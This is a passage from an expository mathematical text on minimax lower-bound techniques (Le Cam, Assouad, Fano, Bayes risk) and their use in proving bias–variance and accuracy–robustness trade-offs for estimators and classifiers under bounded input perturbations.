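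The first inequality replaces both densities by the smaller of the two, and the second uses the assumption about s. The larger risk is at least half the sum, so

$$\max(R_0,R_1) \ge \frac{s}{2}\,\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)\big).$$

In the threshold problem, s is the distance between the two thresholds, 1/(n+1), and 1 − TV is the probability that no sample point falls between them, which is more than 0.36. This gives the earlier lower bound of about 0.18/(n+1).

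For estimating a mean with squared error, the best compromise is the midpoint between the two candidates, so s is Δ²/2. With 100 observations, the bound on the worst-case risk is 0.0015 for means 0.1 apart, 0.0032 for means 0.2 apart and 0.0030 for means 0.3 apart, compared with a risk of 0.01 for the sample mean. The bound is small when the means are too close, because confusing them adds little error, or too far apart, because they are easy to distinguish from the data. A distance of about 2/√n balances these effects and gives a bound proportional to 1/n, which is the correct rate.

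Rigollet and Hütter reach a similar bound by turning the estimator into a guess between the two means. The guess is whichever mean is closer to the estimate, and whenever it is wrong, the estimate is off by at least Δ/2. For squared error this gives a bound half as large, but the method extends to more than two hypotheses. (In their theorem for normal data, the error threshold 2ασ²/n should be 2α²σ²/n.)

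### The price of doing well at one distribution

Le Cam's bound applies only to the larger of two risks, so a learner can still do extremely well at one of the distributions. Brown and Low (1996), in *A Constrained Risk Inequality with Applications to Nonparametric Functional Estimation*, showed at least how large the learner's risk must then be at the other distribution under squared error. Duchi and Ruan (2018), in *A constrained risk inequality for general losses*, extended the result to other losses with a short proof.

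Let $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ be the true values under $P_0$ and $P_1$, a distance Δ apart, and let ρ = 1 + χ²(P₁, P₀). If an estimator's root-mean-square error is at most δ under $P_0$, then under $P_1$ it is at least

$$\Delta - \sqrt{\rho}\,\delta.$$

The proof starts from the fact that every estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies $|\hat\theta-\theta_0| + |\hat\theta-\theta_1| \ge \Delta$. Averaging under $P_1$ gives

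$$\mathbb{E}_1|\hat\theta-\theta_1| \ \ge\ \Delta - \mathbb{E}_1|\hat\theta-\theta_0|.$$

The left side is at most the root-mean-square error under $P_1$. The last term is an average under $P_1$, but the assumption concerns $P_0$. Weighting by the ratio of the densities converts one into the other, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the weight from the error:

$$\mathbb{E}_1|\hat\theta-\theta_0| = \mathbb{E}_0\Big[\frac{p_1}{p_0}\,|\hat\theta-\theta_0|\Big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_0\Big[\frac{p_1^2}{p_0^2}\Big]}\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_0|\hat\theta-\theta_0|^2} \le \sqrt{\rho}\,\delta.$$

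For 100 normal observations with variance 1 and candidate means 0 and 0.2, ρ is e⁴, or 54.6, and its square root is 7.39. If an estimator has a root-mean-square error of 0.01 when the mean is 0, its error when the mean is 0.2 is at least 0.2 − 7.39 × 0.01 = 0.126. The sample mean has an error of 0.1 in both cases, so any estimator that is ten times better at 0 must be at least 26% worse at 0.2. Le Cam's bound on the sum of the two risks gives a lower bound of only 0.079 on the error at 0.2, because it makes little use of how small the first risk is.

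The sample mean multiplied by 0.1 has an error of exactly 0.01 at 0 and an error of 0.18 at 0.2. The lowest possible error at 0.2 is therefore between 0.126 and 0.18. Duchi and Ruan acknowledge that their constants are not always sharp.

Their version for probabilities of error shows a larger effect. If an estimator misses the mean by 0.1 or more only 0.01% of the time when the mean is 0, it must miss by that much at least 86% of the time when the mean is 0.2. The sample mean misses by that much 32% of the time.

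The price rises slowly, however. Duchi and Ruan show that if the expected absolute error at 0 is ε/√n, with ε at most 0.01, then at some other mean it is at least

$$\frac14\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n}}.$$

Reducing ε from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸ only doubles this bound. The existence of a trade-off does not mean that it is expensive.

So far the same risk appears at both distributions, whereas a conflict between accuracy and robustness involves two different risks. The proof still works if $L_0$ and $L_1$ measure different things. If their sum is at least s for every answer, then $\sqrt{L_0}+\sqrt{L_1}$ is at least √s, and the same steps give

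$$\sqrt{R_1} \ge \sqrt{s}-\sqrt{\rho R_0}.$$

Let $L_0$ be the excess standard risk under $P_0$ and $L_1$ the excess adversarial risk under $P_1$. If a learner keeps its excess standard risk within $\varepsilon$ on every distribution in a class that contains $P_0$, and $\rho\varepsilon < s$, then its excess adversarial risk on $P_1$ is at least $(\sqrt{s}-\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon})^2$. The difficult part is finding a pair for which every predictor that is accurate under $P_0$ is vulnerable under $P_1$.

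### Turning the bias–variance trade-off into a theorem

*On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off* (Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber) is the closest precedent for turning a suspected trade-off into a theorem. Its bounds apply to every estimator, including overparametrized ones.

Their main tool is a set of inequalities that limit how much an estimator's average can change from one distribution to another. One of them, for an estimator X, is

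$$\big(\mathbb{E}_Q X-\mathbb{E}_P X\big)^2 \le \chi^2(Q,P)\,\mathrm{Var}_P(X).$$

Let X be an estimator, and let P and Q be distributions with densities p and q. The average of X under Q minus its average under P equals the average under P of (q/p − 1)(X − E_P X). By Cauchy–Schwarz, the size of this difference is at most the standard deviation of X under P times the square root of the chi-squared divergence of Q from P. An estimator with low variance therefore has nearly the same average under both distributions when the divergence is small. But if its bias is at most B under both, and the true values are w apart, its averages must differ by at least w − 2B. So an estimator can't have both low bias and low variance when w is large and the divergence is small.

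This produces a conflict when the unknown is a whole curve and there are too few data to estimate each of its points separately. The conflict does not arise for a single normal mean, where the sample mean has no bias and no unbiased estimator has a lower variance.

Suppose the task is to estimate the height of a curve f at a point x₀ between 0 and 1, from about n evenly spaced observations with noise of variance 1. (The exact results use a continuous version, the Gaussian white noise model.) The chi-square divergence between the data from curves f and g is

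$$\exp\big(n\|f-g\|^2\big)-1, \qquad \|f-g\|^2=\int_0^1 (f(x)-g(x))^2\,dx.$$

The exponential makes the inequality weak when the curves are far apart. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber avoid this by going from f to g through many intermediate curves. In k small steps, the estimator's average changes by at most about $\sqrt{nV}\,\|f-g\|/k$ per step, where V is its largest variance over the class. Adding up the steps gives

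$$V \ge \frac{(w-2B)^2}{n\|f-g\|^2}.$$

Now consider all curves whose slope is never steeper than 1. Let f be a tent-shaped bump with height w/2 at x₀, and let g be the same bump upside down. Their heights at x₀ differ by w, and $\|f-g\|^2$ is w³/3. A narrow bump changes the answer a lot and the data very little. The bound is strongest when w is 6B, which gives

$$V \ge \frac{2}{9nB}.$$

A weighted average of the observations near x₀ reaches this bound exactly, as long as x₀ is at least 3B from the ends of the interval. The weights fall linearly to zero at a distance of 3B from x₀. This estimator has worst-case bias B and variance 2/(9nB). The table shows the resulting curve for n = 1,000.

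| Worst-case bias allowed | Smallest possible worst-case variance | Squared bias plus variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.0222 | 0.0223 |
| 0.025 | 0.0089 | 0.0095 |
| 0.048 | 0.0046 | 0.0069 |
| 0.100 | 0.0022 | 0.0122 |

This is a special case of a theorem that Mark Low proved in 1995. It uses the modulus of continuity, the largest difference in the true answer between two curves at most ε apart:

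$$\omega(\varepsilon) = \sup\{|f(x_0)-g(x_0)| : \|f-g\|\le\varepsilon\}.$$

For the curves above, ω(ε) is (3ε²)^{1/3} when ε is small. Low proved that the smallest possible worst-case variance, given a worst-case bias of at most B, is exactly

$$\frac1n\,\sup_{\varepsilon>0}\ \frac{\big(\omega(\varepsilon)-2B\big)_+^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. The theorem also applies to other linear features of a curve, such as its average over a region, if the class of curves is closed and convex and ω(ε) goes to zero with ε. In these problems, the best pair of hypotheses determines the whole trade-off curve, constants included.

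For general smoothness β, Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber prove that

$$(\text{worst-case bias})^{1/\beta}\times(\text{worst-case variance}) \ge \frac{\text{constant}}{n}.$$

Halving the bias doubles the lower bound on the variance with a limit on slopes (β = 1), and raises it by 41% with a limit on how fast the slope changes (β = 2). An estimator can reach the best possible rate for mean squared error only if its worst-case squared bias and variance are of the same order.

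The theorem has to exclude trivial estimators. If every curve in the class has height below 1, an estimator that always answers 0 has zero variance and a bias below 1, so the product of the two is zero. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber therefore assume that the class contains taller curves, and they consider only estimators with a worst-case bias below 1.

### Trade-offs of different strength

Bias and variance do not have to balance in every problem. Suppose there are n unknown numbers, at most s of them nonzero, and one noisy observation of each. If s is far below √n, the lowest possible worst-case squared error is of order s·log n. Every estimator that achieves this order has a worst-case squared bias of the same order. Its variance must be at least s/2, but if s is smaller than √n by some power of n, a variance of order s is enough. The ratio of squared bias to variance can then grow like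 log n while the estimator keeps the best possible rate.

Reducing this bias greatly increases the variance. For curves, halving the bias raises the variance by a constant factor. In the sparse problem, with s again smaller than √n by a power of n, reducing the squared bias to a small enough fraction of s·log n forces the variance up to nearly order n. Conversely, any estimator with a worst-case variance below s/2 has an infinite worst-case bias.

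In the related problem of estimating only the sum of the squares of the unknown numbers, whether bias and variance conflict depends on s, the number of nonzero values. If s is at least of order √n and the sum has a suitable upper limit, an unbiased estimator achieves the best possible rate. Bias and variance do conflict when s is far below √n.

The strength of the lower bound also depends on how variability is measured. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber (2023), in *Lower bounds for the trade-off between bias and mean absolute deviation*, replace the variance with the average distance between an estimate and its mean. For curves of smoothness β, they prove that if the worst-case bias is at most of order $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+1)}$, the worst-case deviation is at least of that order. An estimator with the optimal bias therefore cannot have a much smaller deviation. But the theorem does not show that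 reducing the bias further increases the deviation, because the underlying inequality, unlike those for variance, does not become stronger as the two distributions approach each other.

### A formal definition that is too broad

*On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off* ends with a discussion of what a trade-off is. Informally, the paper defines it as a restriction on bias that follows from a limit on variance, or the reverse. The formal definition uses a function ψ that takes an estimator's squared bias and variance at every parameter value and never falls when either of them rises. Such a ψ is a trade-off for a set of estimators if

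$$\inf_{\hat\theta}\ \psi\big(\text{squared bias of }\hat\theta,\ \text{variance of }\hat\theta\big)\ge 1.$$

For the curves with limited slope, ψ could be 9nBV/2, where B and V are the worst-case bias and variance.

This definition allows many kinds of theorem, including bounds on the product of two worst cases and bounds that hold at nearly every parameter value, but it also allows results that show no conflict. For example, the worst-case sum of squared bias and variance, divided by the minimax risk, satisfies the definition in any problem where that risk is positive, and so does the constant function ψ = 1. The informal version is the better guide because, like the constrained minimax risk, it limits one quantity and bounds the other.

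### Identical data under both hypotheses

In the examples so far, more data make the two hypotheses easier to distinguish, so the lower bound shrinks as n grows. But if the data have the same distribution under both hypotheses, the total variation distance is 0 for every n, and Le Cam's bound stays at s/2.

This can happen when a system's conditions of use differ from its training conditions. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that trains on one annotator's labels and may later face another's standards. In the proof, the first annotator labels every input 0. The second labels inputs in a region S as 1 and all others as 0. A fraction η of inputs falls in S.

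The training labels come from the first annotator in both cases, so they contain no information about whose labels will count later. Any prediction in S is wrong according to one of the two annotators, so the learner's error rates against them add up to at least η. At least one of these rates is therefore η/2 or more, however large the training set is. If the annotators disagree on 10% of inputs, the worst-case error is at least 5%. Predicting 0 or 1 at random inside S, and 0 elsewhere, achieves a worst-case error of exactly η/2.

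A different kind of data can remove the conflict. Suppose the learner also receives m examples with labels from whichever annotator will judge it. These reveal the annotator's identity as soon as one falls in S, so 1 − TV is $(1-\eta)^m$ and the lower bound becomes

$$\frac{\eta}{2}(1-\eta)^m.$$

With η = 0.1, ten such examples reduce the bound from 5% to 1.7%, and 44 reduce it to about 0.05%. A million more examples from the original annotator would not reduce it. A lower bound that does not depend on n can therefore mean that the learner has the wrong data, even when someone who knew the deployment conditions could choose a perfect predictor.

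The size of the disagreement is often measurable. If several annotators label the same inputs and each always gives the same answer to the same input, their largest pairwise disagreement rate can replace η. Venkatesh and colleagues calculate that, for ten annotators, about 375 inputs are enough to estimate this rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The estimate covers only the standards that the annotators in the study use.

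### When two hypotheses are too few

Two hypotheses often give the right rate when the unknown is a single number, but they give too low a bound when the unknown has many independent parts. Suppose the task is to estimate d means, with n observations of each and noise of variance σ². The minimax risk is σ²d/n. But a learner who knows that only two lists of means are possible needs only the data along the line between them. As Rigollet and Hütter explain, this means no bound from a single pair can grow with d. With 1,000 means, even the best pair gives a bound about 3,000 times too low.

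A lower bound for estimating a single number can also require more than one alternative. Suppose there are 10,000 measurements with noise of variance 1, and either all the true values are 0 or exactly one of them is 2.5. If the learner knows which one might be 2.5, the chi-square divergence between the two cases is about 517, and the learner can often tell which case holds. If it could be any of them with equal probability, the second hypothesis is an average of 10,000 distributions. The divergence falls to about 0.05 and the total variation distance is at most about 0.11, so the two cases are nearly impossible to tell apart. Averaging still gives a valid lower bound because a learner's worst risk over the 10,000 alternatives is at least its average risk over them.

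Classification has the same difficulty when the boundary between labels can vary independently in many places. Confusing two hypotheses that differ in one place causes only a small error, and hypotheses that differ everywhere are easy to tell apart. Adding up the possible errors across all the places requires comparing many hypotheses at once, as the methods of Fano and Assouad do.

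## Lower bounds from many hypotheses and the data cost of robustness

Suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into 1,000 equal pieces, each with its own label of 0 or 1. A learner can learn a piece's label only from an example in that piece. With 1,000 random examples, it misses 37% of the pieces on average and has to guess their labels, so it gets about 18% of inputs wrong.

A bound from two hypotheses comes nowhere near this figure. Even the best pair of labellings gives a lower bound of only about 0.0002.

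### Assouad's lemma

Assouad's lemma adds up the small errors that a learner makes in many separate places. To use it, choose m places where the truth can take one of two forms independently, which gives 2^m hypotheses. The learner's loss must be a sum of one loss per place. At each place, the losses under the two forms must add up to at least s, whatever the learner answers. Let T be the largest total variation distance between the datasets of two hypotheses that differ in only one place. Then every learner satisfies

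$$\text{worst-case risk} \ \ge\ \frac{ms}{2}\,(1-T).$$

The proof applies Le Cam's two-point bound to each place, pairing each hypothesis with the one that differs from it only there. The learner's risks at that place under the two hypotheses add up to at least s(1 − T), so its average risk there over all hypotheses is at least s(1 − T)/2. Summing over the m places shows that the average total risk is at least the right side, and the worst risk is at least the average.

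In the example, m is 1,000 and s is 0.001. Two labellings that differ in one piece produce the same data unless an example falls in that piece, so 1 − T is the probability that none does, which is 0.999^1000, or 0.368. The bound is half of this, 0.184. A learner that memorizes the labels it has seen and guesses the others at random has exactly this risk.

### Fano's inequality

Some losses do not split into places. Fano's inequality needs only a long list of hypotheses that are hard to tell apart.

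Suppose someone picks one of M hypotheses at random and the learner tries to identify it from the data. Let p be the probability of a wrong guess. Identifying the hypothesis takes ln M nats of information. The data supply I nats, the mutual information between the hypothesis and the data, so ln M − I are missing. Now imagine a helper who knows the answer and corrects the guess. Telling the learner whether the guess is right takes at most ln 2 nats. If it is wrong, naming the true hypothesis takes at most ln M more. The missing information is therefore at most ln 2 + p ln M, which gives

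$$p \ \ge\ 1-\frac{I+\ln 2}{\ln M}, \qquad I \ \le\ \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}(P_j\,\|\,Q).$$

Here P_j is the distribution of the data under hypothesis j, and Q can be any reference distribution. A good choice of Q lies close to all the P_j.

Suppose that among 10,000 measurements with noise of variance 1, one has a true value of 2.5 and the others have a true value of 0, and the task is to find the raised one. If Q is the distribution with every true value equal to 0, each divergence is 2.5²/2, or 3.125. Since ln 10,000 is 9.21, every method picks the wrong measurement at least 58% of the time. The best method, picking the largest measurement, is wrong about 90% of the time. With only two candidates, it would be wrong 4% of the time.

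The inequality also applies to estimation. If the true values under any two hypotheses are at least 2δ apart, an estimate that is off by less than δ identifies the hypothesis. Every estimator is therefore off by δ or more with probability at least p.

*Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) bounds the error in estimating a whole curve by using J curves that are all within ε of a base curve and at least a fixed fraction of ε apart. With noise of variance 1, the divergence between each curve's data and the base curve's data is at most nε²/2. If ln J is at least nε² + 2 ln 2, Fano's inequality gives p ≥ 1/2.

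This condition determines the standard rate. Each hypothesis is the base curve plus some subset of small bumps of width h. With d input features, about h^(−d) bumps fit, so ln J can be of that order. If the curves have smoothness β, the bumps can be about h^β high, which makes ε of order h^β. The condition then becomes h^(−d) ≥ nh^(2β), up to constants, and the widest bumps that satisfy it have h of order $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$. Therefore, no estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error below the order of $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$.

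### Averaging over a prior

A learner's worst risk over a class is at least its average risk under any prior (a probability distribution over the members of the class). A learner achieves the lowest average risk by updating the prior on the data and giving the best answer under the resulting posterior distribution. Calculating this minimum average risk therefore gives a lower bound on every learner's worst risk.

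For example, suppose we estimate 1,000 unknown means from 100 observations of each, with noise of variance 1. The sample means have an expected total squared error of 10. Under a standard normal prior for each mean, the lowest error any estimator can average is 1,000/101, or about 9.90, and a wider prior brings this as close to 10 as we like. Assouad's lemma gives a lower bound of at most 3.3 for the same problem.

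Assouad's lemma and Fano's inequality also average the risk over a prior, in their case a uniform one over the hypotheses. But they only bound that average from below, whereas this approach calculates it exactly. The exact calculation preserves the constants and requires a tractable posterior.

| Technique | Kind of claim | What to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Le Cam's two-point bound | A single number is hard to estimate, or two cases are hard to tell apart | Total variation between the two datasets; the smallest possible sum of the two losses |
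| Constrained risk inequality | A learner that does very well on one distribution must do badly on another | Chi-square divergence; the smallest possible sum of the two losses |
| Assouad's lemma | Small errors add up over many places | Total variation after a change in one place; the loss per place |
| Fano's inequality | A whole curve, or one item among many, is hard to identify | The number of hypotheses; their separation; their average divergence from a reference |
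| Averaging over a prior | A number of examples or a constant must be exact | The posterior; the lowest risk under it |
| Reduction | The problem contains another whose lower bound is known | A way to turn any solution of the new problem into a solution of the old one |

### How much more data does robustness need?

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) averaged over a prior to compare the data needed for low standard risk with the data needed for low adversarial risk. They started from the same kind of puzzle as Yin and colleagues. A network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs withstood attacks on its training images far better than attacks on new ones, though its accuracy on new images without an attack was about 87%.

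In the model, the two labels +1 and −1 are equally common, and an input with label y has d features drawn from N(yθ, σ²I). The vector θ has Euclidean norm √d, so a typical entry is about 1 in magnitude. The noise level σ is a small constant times d^{1/4}, and the attacker may change each feature by up to r.

One example (x, y) is enough for a standard risk of at most 1%. The learner uses the entries of yx as weights and predicts the sign of the weighted sum. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise averages out over so many features.

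Robustness takes more. Averaging yx over n examples gives an adversarial risk of at most 1% if n is at least a constant times r²√d, for r between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ from a standard normal prior and prove that every learner has an average adversarial risk of at least (1 − 1/d)/2 if

$$n \ \le\ c\,\frac{r^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

where c is a constant. For a fixed r, the data requirement therefore grows like √d, up to a logarithm, whereas one example is always enough for standard accuracy. The bound covers all predictors and learners with unlimited computing time.

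The proof starts from the learner's posterior for θ after n examples, which is a normal distribution with some mean z. Given these examples, new inputs with label +1 are centred on z and those with label −1 on −z. If no entry of z is larger than r, the attacker can subtract yz from each input. Both classes are then centred on 0 with the same spread, and no predictor can do better than chance. The entries of z are small when data are scarce, and log d appears because the largest of d random entries has to be below r.

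Bhagoji and colleagues removed the gap between the upper and lower bounds by calculating the lowest possible average risk exactly. The argument above counts only the cases in which the attacker can make the two classes identical, but a learner also makes mistakes when the classes remain slightly different after an attack. Once the posterior is known, the learner faces two normal distributions with known means, and the optimal-transport formula gives the lowest adversarial risk for that pair.

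The table applies the bounds to 100 million features with σ = 50 and r = 0.25. A single example then gives a standard risk of 0.003%.

| Examples | Lower bound from identical classes | Lowest possible adversarial risk | Adversarial risk of plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 48% | 50% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| 37 | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| 117 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

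The first lower bound gives no useful constraint beyond about five examples, although a risk of 1% requires 37. Plain averaging needs about three times as many. The best learner moves each estimated mean towards zero by r and ignores features whose estimate is smaller than r. As d grows with r fixed, the exact formula gives a requirement of order r²√d/log d. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues therefore has the right order for this prior, and averaging uses more data than necessary.

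The kind of data matters as much as the number of features. Schmidt and colleagues also study features that are always −1 or +1 and agree with the label slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for standard accuracy, but linear predictors need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to withstand even small attacks. The proof resembles Assouad's lemma, because each feature could point either way and a few examples leave the learner unsure about every one. However, rounding each feature first, as in Nakkiran's example, makes the one-example rule robust to any attack with r below 1, so the need for extra data was a property of linear predictors.

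Experiments with real images agree with both models. On house numbers, with more than 600,000 training images available, standard accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than accuracy under attack did. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer to networks trained on them greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. These results are for particular networks and training methods, so they cannot show how much data the best possible learner would need.

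### When is a higher data cost a trade-off?

Needing more data for robustness is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness only if learners that suit one goal are unsuitable for the other. In the example with 100 million features, the best robust learner with 37 examples has a standard risk far below one in a billion, so someone who collects 37 examples instead of one gets robustness without any noticeable loss of accuracy.

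*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* makes it possible to compare the two goals more generally. The paper allows any covariance Σ between the features and a wide range of attacks. Its authors, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, measure difficulty by the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio,

$$S = 2\min_{z}\ \sqrt{(\mu-z)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)},$$

where the class means are μ and −μ, and z ranges over the shifts that the attacker may make. The attacker moves the two means as close together as possible, and S is the distance that remains, in units of the noise. Without an attack, S is the usual signal-to-noise ratio.

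Two problems that are equally easy without an attack can differ greatly in difficulty under one. In both of the following cases, the noise has variance 1, the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio is 12, and the attacker can change each of d features by up to 6/√d. If every entry of μ is 6/√d, the attacker can erase the whole difference between the classes, and the best adversarial risk is one half. If μ has a single entry of 6 and zeros elsewhere, the best adversarial risk is about one in a billion when d is large.

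The lowest possible adversarial risk is Φ(−S/2). For the excess above it, Dan and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound of the form

$$e^{-S^2/8}\ \frac dn,$$

apart from a factor of S in the upper bound and 1/S in the lower bound. The two match in their dependence on d and n.

The lower bound comes from a reduction to ordinary classification. Shifting the inputs by the best z gives a standard problem with the same S, for which a lower bound was already known. For a fixed predictor, the excess adversarial risk is at least the excess standard risk in the shifted problem. The printed proof does not account for the learner training on unshifted data, which can be more informative than shifted data. The theorem still holds, because the class includes distributions whose means and noise are both so large that the attack hardly matters. The bound therefore describes the hardest noise level,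 and a learner may do better when the noise level is fixed.

For a straight-line attack and noise of variance 1 in every direction, the price of robustness is easy to calculate. If μ has length m, robustness requires about

$$e^{\,rm-r^2/2}$$

times as much data for the same excess risk. The factor is 2.6 for m = 4 and r = 0.25, and 33 for m = 4 and r = 1. Yet the best standard and best robust predictors are identical here, because both take the sign of the input's component along μ. A learner that estimates μ by averaging approaches both optima, so there is a price but no trade-off.

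This changes when the attacker can alter each feature separately, because the best robust predictor then ignores the weakest features, as in the earlier example from Bhagoji and colleagues, and so differs from the best standard predictor. One simulation by Dan and colleagues has 50 features, one with mean 1.1 and 49 with mean 0.1, and r is 0.1. The averaging learner approaches the best standard predictor, and its adversarial risk levels off 0.04 above the minimum, however much data it gets. Their proposed learner first subtracts the best permitted shift from the estimated means, so it approaches the best robust predictor. Its adversarial risk approaches the minimum, but its standard risk approaches 13.6%, compared with 9.6% for the averaging learner.

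### Separated classes

Robust learning can require more data even when the classes don't overlap. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) considers distributions for which some linear predictor makes no mistakes even under attack. It also caps the ratio of the data's diameter to the margin, which is the distance from the best linear boundary to the nearest possible input.

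The maximum-margin learner places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples. Its expected standard risk is at most of order 1/n, whatever the number of features d. But for any algorithm that learns a linear predictor, some distribution in the class makes the expected adversarial risk at least of order d/n. A robust boundary must be in almost exactly the right position, and only examples close to the margin help locate it.

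With unlimited data there is no conflict, because one predictor has zero risk both with and without an attack. For straight-line attacks, the maximum-margin learner also achieves both rates, up to a logarithm. Its boundary stays at least r away from every training example, so it makes no training errors under attack. The VC dimension of linear predictors under attack is still d + 1, so by standard theory the learner's adversarial risk is at most on the order of d/n times a logarithm. A designer who wants robustness needs about d times as much data but can use the same learner.

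A little more separation removes the dependence on d, the number of features. If some linear predictor withstands attacks of size r + γ, Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose adversarial risk at radius r is at most of order D²/(γ²n), where D is the diameter of the input space. This bound is weak when γ is small.

### Regression under attack

In regression, the cost of an attack is a separate term in the error rate. Peng and Yang study the estimation of a curve f from noisy observations at n random points with d features. The attacker moves each new input by up to r, and the learner's answer must still match the height of the curve at the original point. The adversarial risk of an estimator $\hat f$ is

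$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\big|\hat f(x')-f(X)\big|^2.$$

For curves of smoothness β, they prove that the minimax adversarial risk is equal, up to constants, to

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} \;+\; r^{2\min(\beta,1)}.$$

The first term is the standard rate, and the second is the effect of the attack, which remains even if the learner knows the curve. On a curve with slope 1, for example, moving the input by r changes the correct answer by r, and the learner cannot tell which way the attacker moved the input.

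Small attacks do not affect the rate. The critical attack size, at which the two terms are equal, is $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$ for β up to 1 and $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ for larger β. Ignoring constants, with one feature and 1,000 observations, it is 0.1 for β = 1 and about 0.06 for β = 2. Up to β = 1, the critical size grows with smoothness, because a smoother curve changes less when the attacker moves the input a short distance. Above β = 1, it shrinks, because the learner can estimate a smoother curve more accurately while the attack term stays the same.

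A flat base curve is enough to prove the standard rate, but the lower bound on adversarial risk needs a different one, because an attack has no effect on a flat curve. Peng and Yang use curves that rise and fall enough for an attack to matter, and show that any estimate close to such a curve must vary by a similar amount. Every accurate estimator is therefore vulnerable. An inaccurate estimator also has a high adversarial risk, so giving up accuracy does not improve the rate, and the result is not a true trade-off.

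To rule out a trade-off in rates, we need one estimator that achieves both. The simplest case is when the loss is the largest error anywhere on the curve. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, prove that the minimax adversarial risk is then of the same order as the standard minimax risk plus the largest loss that an attack causes when the learner knows the curve. The result covers any class of curves. By the triangle inequality,

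$$|\hat f(x')-f(x)| \ \le\ |\hat f(x')-f(x')| + |f(x')-f(x)|.$$

The first term on the right is the estimator's ordinary error at x′. The second is at most twice the unavoidable loss from the attack. So any estimator with the best standard rate also has the best adversarial rate, for every attack size.

Average squared error needs more care, because an estimator can be badly wrong at a huge number of isolated points without any effect on its standard risk. A random input almost never hits one of these points exactly, but if they are close enough together, an attacker can always reach one, even with a tiny r. Some estimators with the best standard rate therefore have a very poor adversarial risk.

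Peng and Yang avoid this by dividing the input space into small cells and fitting one polynomial to the data around each. For attacks of size up to $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, the usual cell size for standard estimation also gives the best adversarial rate, so one estimator achieves both rates. For larger attacks, their theorem uses cells about as wide as r, which can increase the standard risk.

Peng and Yang also construct an estimator that chooses the amount of smoothing from the data, without requiring r or β. For the largest error, it achieves both rates at every attack size. For average squared error, it achieves them up to a logarithmic factor, and they leave open whether this factor is necessary when r and β are unknown. The ratio in the test for a trade-off can therefore grow at most logarithmically, whereas in classification under attack it can grow much faster.

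Even the logarithm seems avoidable if β is known. Suppose the learner keeps the usual cell width h, of order $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, when r is larger than h. The attacker can then choose the worst of about (r/h)^d cells, which multiplies the squared estimation error by a factor of order log(r/h). But the attack term grows by a power of r/h, which outweighs the logarithm, so the usual cells should give both rates at every attack size.

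A conflict can still exist in the constants. When the curve is known, the best prediction under attack is the midpoint between its highest and lowest values within r of the given input. This midpoint can differ from the curve's value at that input, which is the best prediction without an attack. In one simulation with 200 observations, Peng and Yang applied this midpoint correction to an estimated curve and reduced its adversarial risk from 0.0273 to 0.0221.

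## A matched trade-off curve for classification under attack

In regression, an attack adds a term to the error rate, but Peng and Yang found that one estimator can have essentially the best standard rate and the best adversarial rate. An attack can do more damage in classification, because moving an input a tiny distance across a boundary changes the predicted label completely. In a November 2026 paper, Yanhang Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that over a wide range of attack radii, no learner can achieve the best standard and adversarial rates together. They also derive the lowest adversarial risk possible for each limit on standard risk, with matching upper and lower bounds.

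### Which distributions the theorem covers

Inputs lie in the cube $[0,1]^d$, and η(x) is the probability that input x has label 1. The best standard predictor assigns label 1 wherever η(x) is at least one half. The attacker may move an input up to a straight-line distance r but must keep it in the cube. Distributions in the class satisfy three conditions.

The smoothness condition limits how fast η can change. For a smoothness β of at most 1, it requires

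$$|\eta(x)-\eta(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\|^{\beta}$$

for some constant L. With β = 1 this is a limit on the slope, and a smaller β allows more abrupt changes over short distances.

The margin condition limits how many inputs have labels that are close to a coin toss:

$$P\{|\eta(X)-\tfrac12|\le t\} \le C\,t^{\alpha}\quad\text{for every } t>0.$$

A larger margin exponent α means fewer ambiguous inputs.

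The density condition requires the input density to lie between two positive constants everywhere in the cube, so no region is empty or extremely crowded.

Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, studied standard risk under conditions of this kind. They proved that when αβ is at most d, the minimax excess standard risk is of order

$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}.$$

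With n examples, a learner can estimate η to within about $\delta = n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, so it usually picks the less probable label only where η is within about δ of one half. Such inputs have a probability of order δ^α, and each of these mistakes adds at most about 2δ to the excess risk. The total is therefore of order δ^{1+α}, which explains the exponent.

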